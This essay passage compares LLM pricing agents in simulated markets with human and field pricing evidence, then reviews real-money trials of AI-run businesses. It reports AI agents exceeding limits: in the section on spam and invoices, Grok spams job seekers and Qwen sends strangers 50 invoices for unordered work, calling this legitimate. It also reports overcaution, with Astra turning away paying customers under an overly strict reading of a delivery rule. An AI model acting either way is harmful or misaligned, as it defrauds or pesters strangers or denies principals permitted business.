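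The output experiment by Deshpande and Jacobson doesn't allow such a comparison, because its five firms also differed in size.

People can also keep prices up without threatening each other. *24* describes a pricing experiment in which each extra unit costs more to make, so many prices are equilibria. With more than two firms, the most common market price was 24, and a simple model in which firms imitate each other reproduces this result. The LLM sellers that matched their rivals' prices but barely punished undercutting may therefore have behaved more like people than the standard theory of retaliation implies.

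Human and LLM markets differ most clearly in the effects of communication. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) let human sellers talk in some Bertrand markets but not in others, and talking raised profits for any number of firms. But it lowered the Gemini agents' median prices in Neves and Bussmann's study, and the sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' double auctions raised their asking prices so far that they lost trade. LLM sellers readily propose agreements, but in these experiments they were worse than people at profiting from them.

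### Pricing software at petrol stations

Keppo and colleagues note that companies have adopted LLM pricing so recently that hardly any field data exist. The best evidence on older pricing software comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied the period around 2017, when such software became widely available. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. A station might adopt software because its market was already changing, so they used adoption decisions made by the brand's headquarters to allow for this.

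Margins rose only where a station had competitors. In the 2020 version of the study, margins in two-station markets didn't rise when one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. This suggests that the effect of one station's software depends on whether its competitor uses it too, because software that simply made each adopter charge more should have raised margins somewhat even with a single adopter.

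This finding, measured at German stations, points in the same direction as one simulated pattern, in which similar pricing programs compete less with each other than with something different. Keppo and colleagues cite it in support of their finding that prices fell when an LLM faced a Q-learning program. The match is only in direction, because a German station without the software still had a person or a simpler system setting its prices, while the LLM's opponent was a trained program. Some mixed pairs in the simulations also behaved differently from the German ones. When a patient agent met a short-sighted one, the price ended about halfway between the price set by two patient agents and the price set by two short-sighted ones.

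German margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software, whereas pairs of patient LLM agents settled on high prices after an average of 195 rounds. A round has no fixed length in real time, so the simulations don't show whether an LLM-run petrol station would take days or months to reach high prices.

### Price cycles

Petrol prices in some cities rise suddenly and then fall in small steps until they jump again. Economists call this an *Edgeworth cycle*. Stations undercut each other until margins are thin, then one restores a high price and the others soon follow. Noel (2007), in *Edgeworth Price Cycles*, recorded prices at 22 Toronto stations every 12 hours for about four months. Large companies tended to lead the increases, while small ones tended to lead the undercutting.

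This resembles the anchor-and-harvest pattern in the experiment by Bichler and colleagues, where one LLM agent led the increases and the other led the undercutting. So far, the two patterns are known to match only in general shape. The LLM pattern comes from a single run, and nobody has compared its cycle length, jump size or number of small cuts with petrol data. The roles also have different causes, since in Toronto they went with company size, while the LLM firms were equal in size and differed in what they could see.

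Price leadership has a closer parallel in the petrol market of Perth, Australia. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) uses years of price data to show how BP, the largest seller, taught its rivals a common pricing pattern. BP led price increases and experimented with their timing until the others followed, and retail margins rose. In Lee's experiment, markets with Gemini also settled at higher prices because Gemini opened high. But there is no sign that Gemini was teaching its rivals. It opened at the same price in every market, and it usually earned less than the firms that followed it.

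### Habit in household purchases

Shopping records can be used to test brand loyalty because they show the same household buying the same kind of product many times. But it is hard to separate habit from stable taste. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, studied purchases of margarine and chilled orange juice. They allowed tastes to vary widely between households and still found that a past purchase made a repeat purchase more likely. They then shuffled the order of each household's purchases, which preserves tastes but removes any effect of the latest purchase on the next one. The apparent habit disappeared in the shuffled data, as expected if the habit was real.

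Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, followed American households that had moved between states where different brands were popular. Soon after moving, the households closed about 60% of the gap between the buying patterns of their old state and their new one. The rest took decades to fade because past experience still affected what they bought, even though they now saw the same shelves and prices as their neighbours.

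In a 2009 study, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi built a pricing model from data on everyday groceries and found that prices could be up to 18% lower with such loyalty than without it. Firms' incentive to cut prices to win customers outweighed their incentive to charge existing customers more. The two-period duopoly with a habit bonus showed a weaker effect of the same kind, with slightly lower total profit.

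Nothing comparable has been measured in LLM customers. Zhao and colleagues report brand loyalty in their restaurant town, but apart from the name it has nothing in common with the grocery results. The shuffling test would be an easy first step, since it needs only a record of who ate where each day. It would work poorly in runs where one restaurant held nearly the whole market, because shuffling the visits of a customer who never switches changes nothing.

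The other findings from the restaurant town have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues report that differentiation, imitation and attention to customers' needs each appeared in 100% of runs, and link each to an established theory. But almost any pair of owners that revised their menus daily for 15 days would show each behaviour at least once. A comparison with real restaurants would need a rate, such as how many days pass before a rival copies a successful dish. Popularity effects are better established because the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues measured LLMs and people on the same scale. It found that the LLMs overreacted.

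### Have the models just read the textbook?

Even a close match between simulated and real markets might mean little if the model is repeating economics it has read. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection to their own study, suspecting that GPT-4 had memorised popular theories and examples and that their prompts triggered the corresponding behaviour. A simulated restaurant owner might then introduce a signature dish because marketing books recommend it, regardless of what its rival is doing.

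An LLM's training on economics texts matters less when the simulation represents companies that let a model set their prices. Those models were trained on the same texts, and customers pay the resulting prices however the model arrived at them. The training is a serious problem when the LLM stands in for human managers. The simulation could then confirm what economists have already written, but it would be unreliable where they have written nothing or are wrong.

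Some results look as if the agents applied a textbook rule where it doesn't hold. When Keppo and colleagues ran the logit duopoly with GPT-5-mini, two short-sighted agents charged 1.05 on average, barely above the unit cost of 1. Two patient agents told to avoid collusion did the same. The textbook rule that competition drives prices down to cost applies to identical products. The products here differ, and the competitive price is 1.47. With 100 customers, a firm earns about 2.3 per round when both charge 1.05, and it could earn about 7.9 by raising only its own price to 1.33. The short-sighted agents were therefore failing badly at their only goal, immediate profit. Careless undercutting could also have brought prices this low, and the averages don't distinguish the two explanations.

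Smith's market provides evidence on the other side. His experiment is among the most famous in economics, and models' training data very probably includes many descriptions of how its prices converge. Prices still failed to converge when models did the trading. Exposure to those descriptions is evidently not enough to produce convergence, at least when it depends on many traders that are each given only their own limit. Training on accounts of the human song experiment also would not explain why models overreacted to popular songs, exaggerating the human effect several times over.

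A market with unfamiliar rules would test the objection. Suppose three firms compete and every customer buys from the one with the middle price. An agent that follows the usual advice to undercut its rivals will sell nothing, while one that learns from its sales will try to price between them. Researchers could run two versions, one that states the rule in the prompt and one that leaves the agents to discover it. Human players in the same market would provide a benchmark that could not have been in any model's training data.

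Nobody appears to have published such a test for competing LLM firms, but Garra's hidden penalty came close. With the profit prompt, the DeepSeek agents lowered their prices although nobody had told them why high prices had become less profitable, and no textbook describes the penalty's formula. This suggests that agents can learn from their results as well as from their training text, although lowering a price that earns too little is a common response.

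Passing a test with strange rules would show that an agent can adapt when familiar advice fails. In an ordinary market, the same agent might still rely on that advice because it works well enough, as human managers do. A useful comparison would therefore test whether people and LLMs make the same mistakes under the strange rules and correct them at the same speed.

### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

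Trials with real money avoid part of the problem, since no model can have read how a newly invented business will turn out. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each invented and ran five online businesses. Under the rules described by Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a payment system. It had to deliver within 24 hours, offer easy refunds and sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Agents could not contact strangers to find customers. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours.

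| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models, so a business that bought and sold nothing would have ranked above them all. Astra ranked first because it spent the least. It interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor it could have served in time.

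Fable was the only model that sold steadily. Most of its revenue came from same-day funeral programmes and energy reports that builders need for permits. It got all its customers through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its sales would have been about $1,640, nearly covering its costs of about $1,710, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. Fable seems to have been weaker at turning visitors into buyers than at finding something to sell.

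Andon Labs reports that an earlier version of Astra did much better in the simulated vending business, turning $500 into an average of more than $15,000. The two results can't be compared directly as measures of the model's ability, because a simulated machine has passing customers from the first day and a year to earn back its costs, while these businesses had to find their first customers in three days.

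The trial also provides very little evidence about competition between AI firms. The models were ranked against each other, but they sold products such as funeral programmes and Santa visits, which don't compete for the same customers, and no agent had to respond to another's price cut. They competed mainly with existing businesses, mostly run by people, whose prices and reactions nobody recorded. Some agents, particularly those selling Christmas products, may have bid against each other for the same advertising space, but the published results don't report whether this happened.

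### Spam, invoices and a free fridge

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial with fewer restrictions. Seven models each got $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together they spent about $360 on purchases and used about $2,800 worth of computing.

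Only 11 genuine visitors reached the agents' websites. Even if each had been as likely to buy as a typical visitor who clicks on an advertisement, the chance of no sales would have been about 64%. The lack of revenue is therefore evidence that the agents couldn't attract customers, but it can't be used to judge their prices or products. Almost all of the agents also chose to sleep for most of the available time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

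The misconduct is more informative. Grok collected the addresses of job seekers who had posted in a public thread and repeatedly sent them offers of a paid CV service. After email providers blocked its messages, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 used invoices instead, because the payment company would deliver them. It sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had never ordered. It briefly considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. The vending simulation had left open whether agents behave badly only because they suspect that the people they deal with are not real. Here the recipients were real and some had written back to complain, although the agents may still have thought it was a test.

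In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because Claude gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Claude also charged $3 for a can of Coke Zero that staff could get for free from a fridge next to the shop, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. The fridge was the closest thing to a competitor in any of these trials. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the experiment is poor evidence about current ones.

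Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the café's first two weeks, in which an agent called Mona had a lease, a budget and full control of operations. Early sales at such a café are hard to interpret because some customers come to see an AI run it, and they may not return or care much about the price of coffee. Two neighbouring cafés run by different agents would test rivalry better, especially if the researchers made one cut its prices on randomly chosen days and recorded what the other did.
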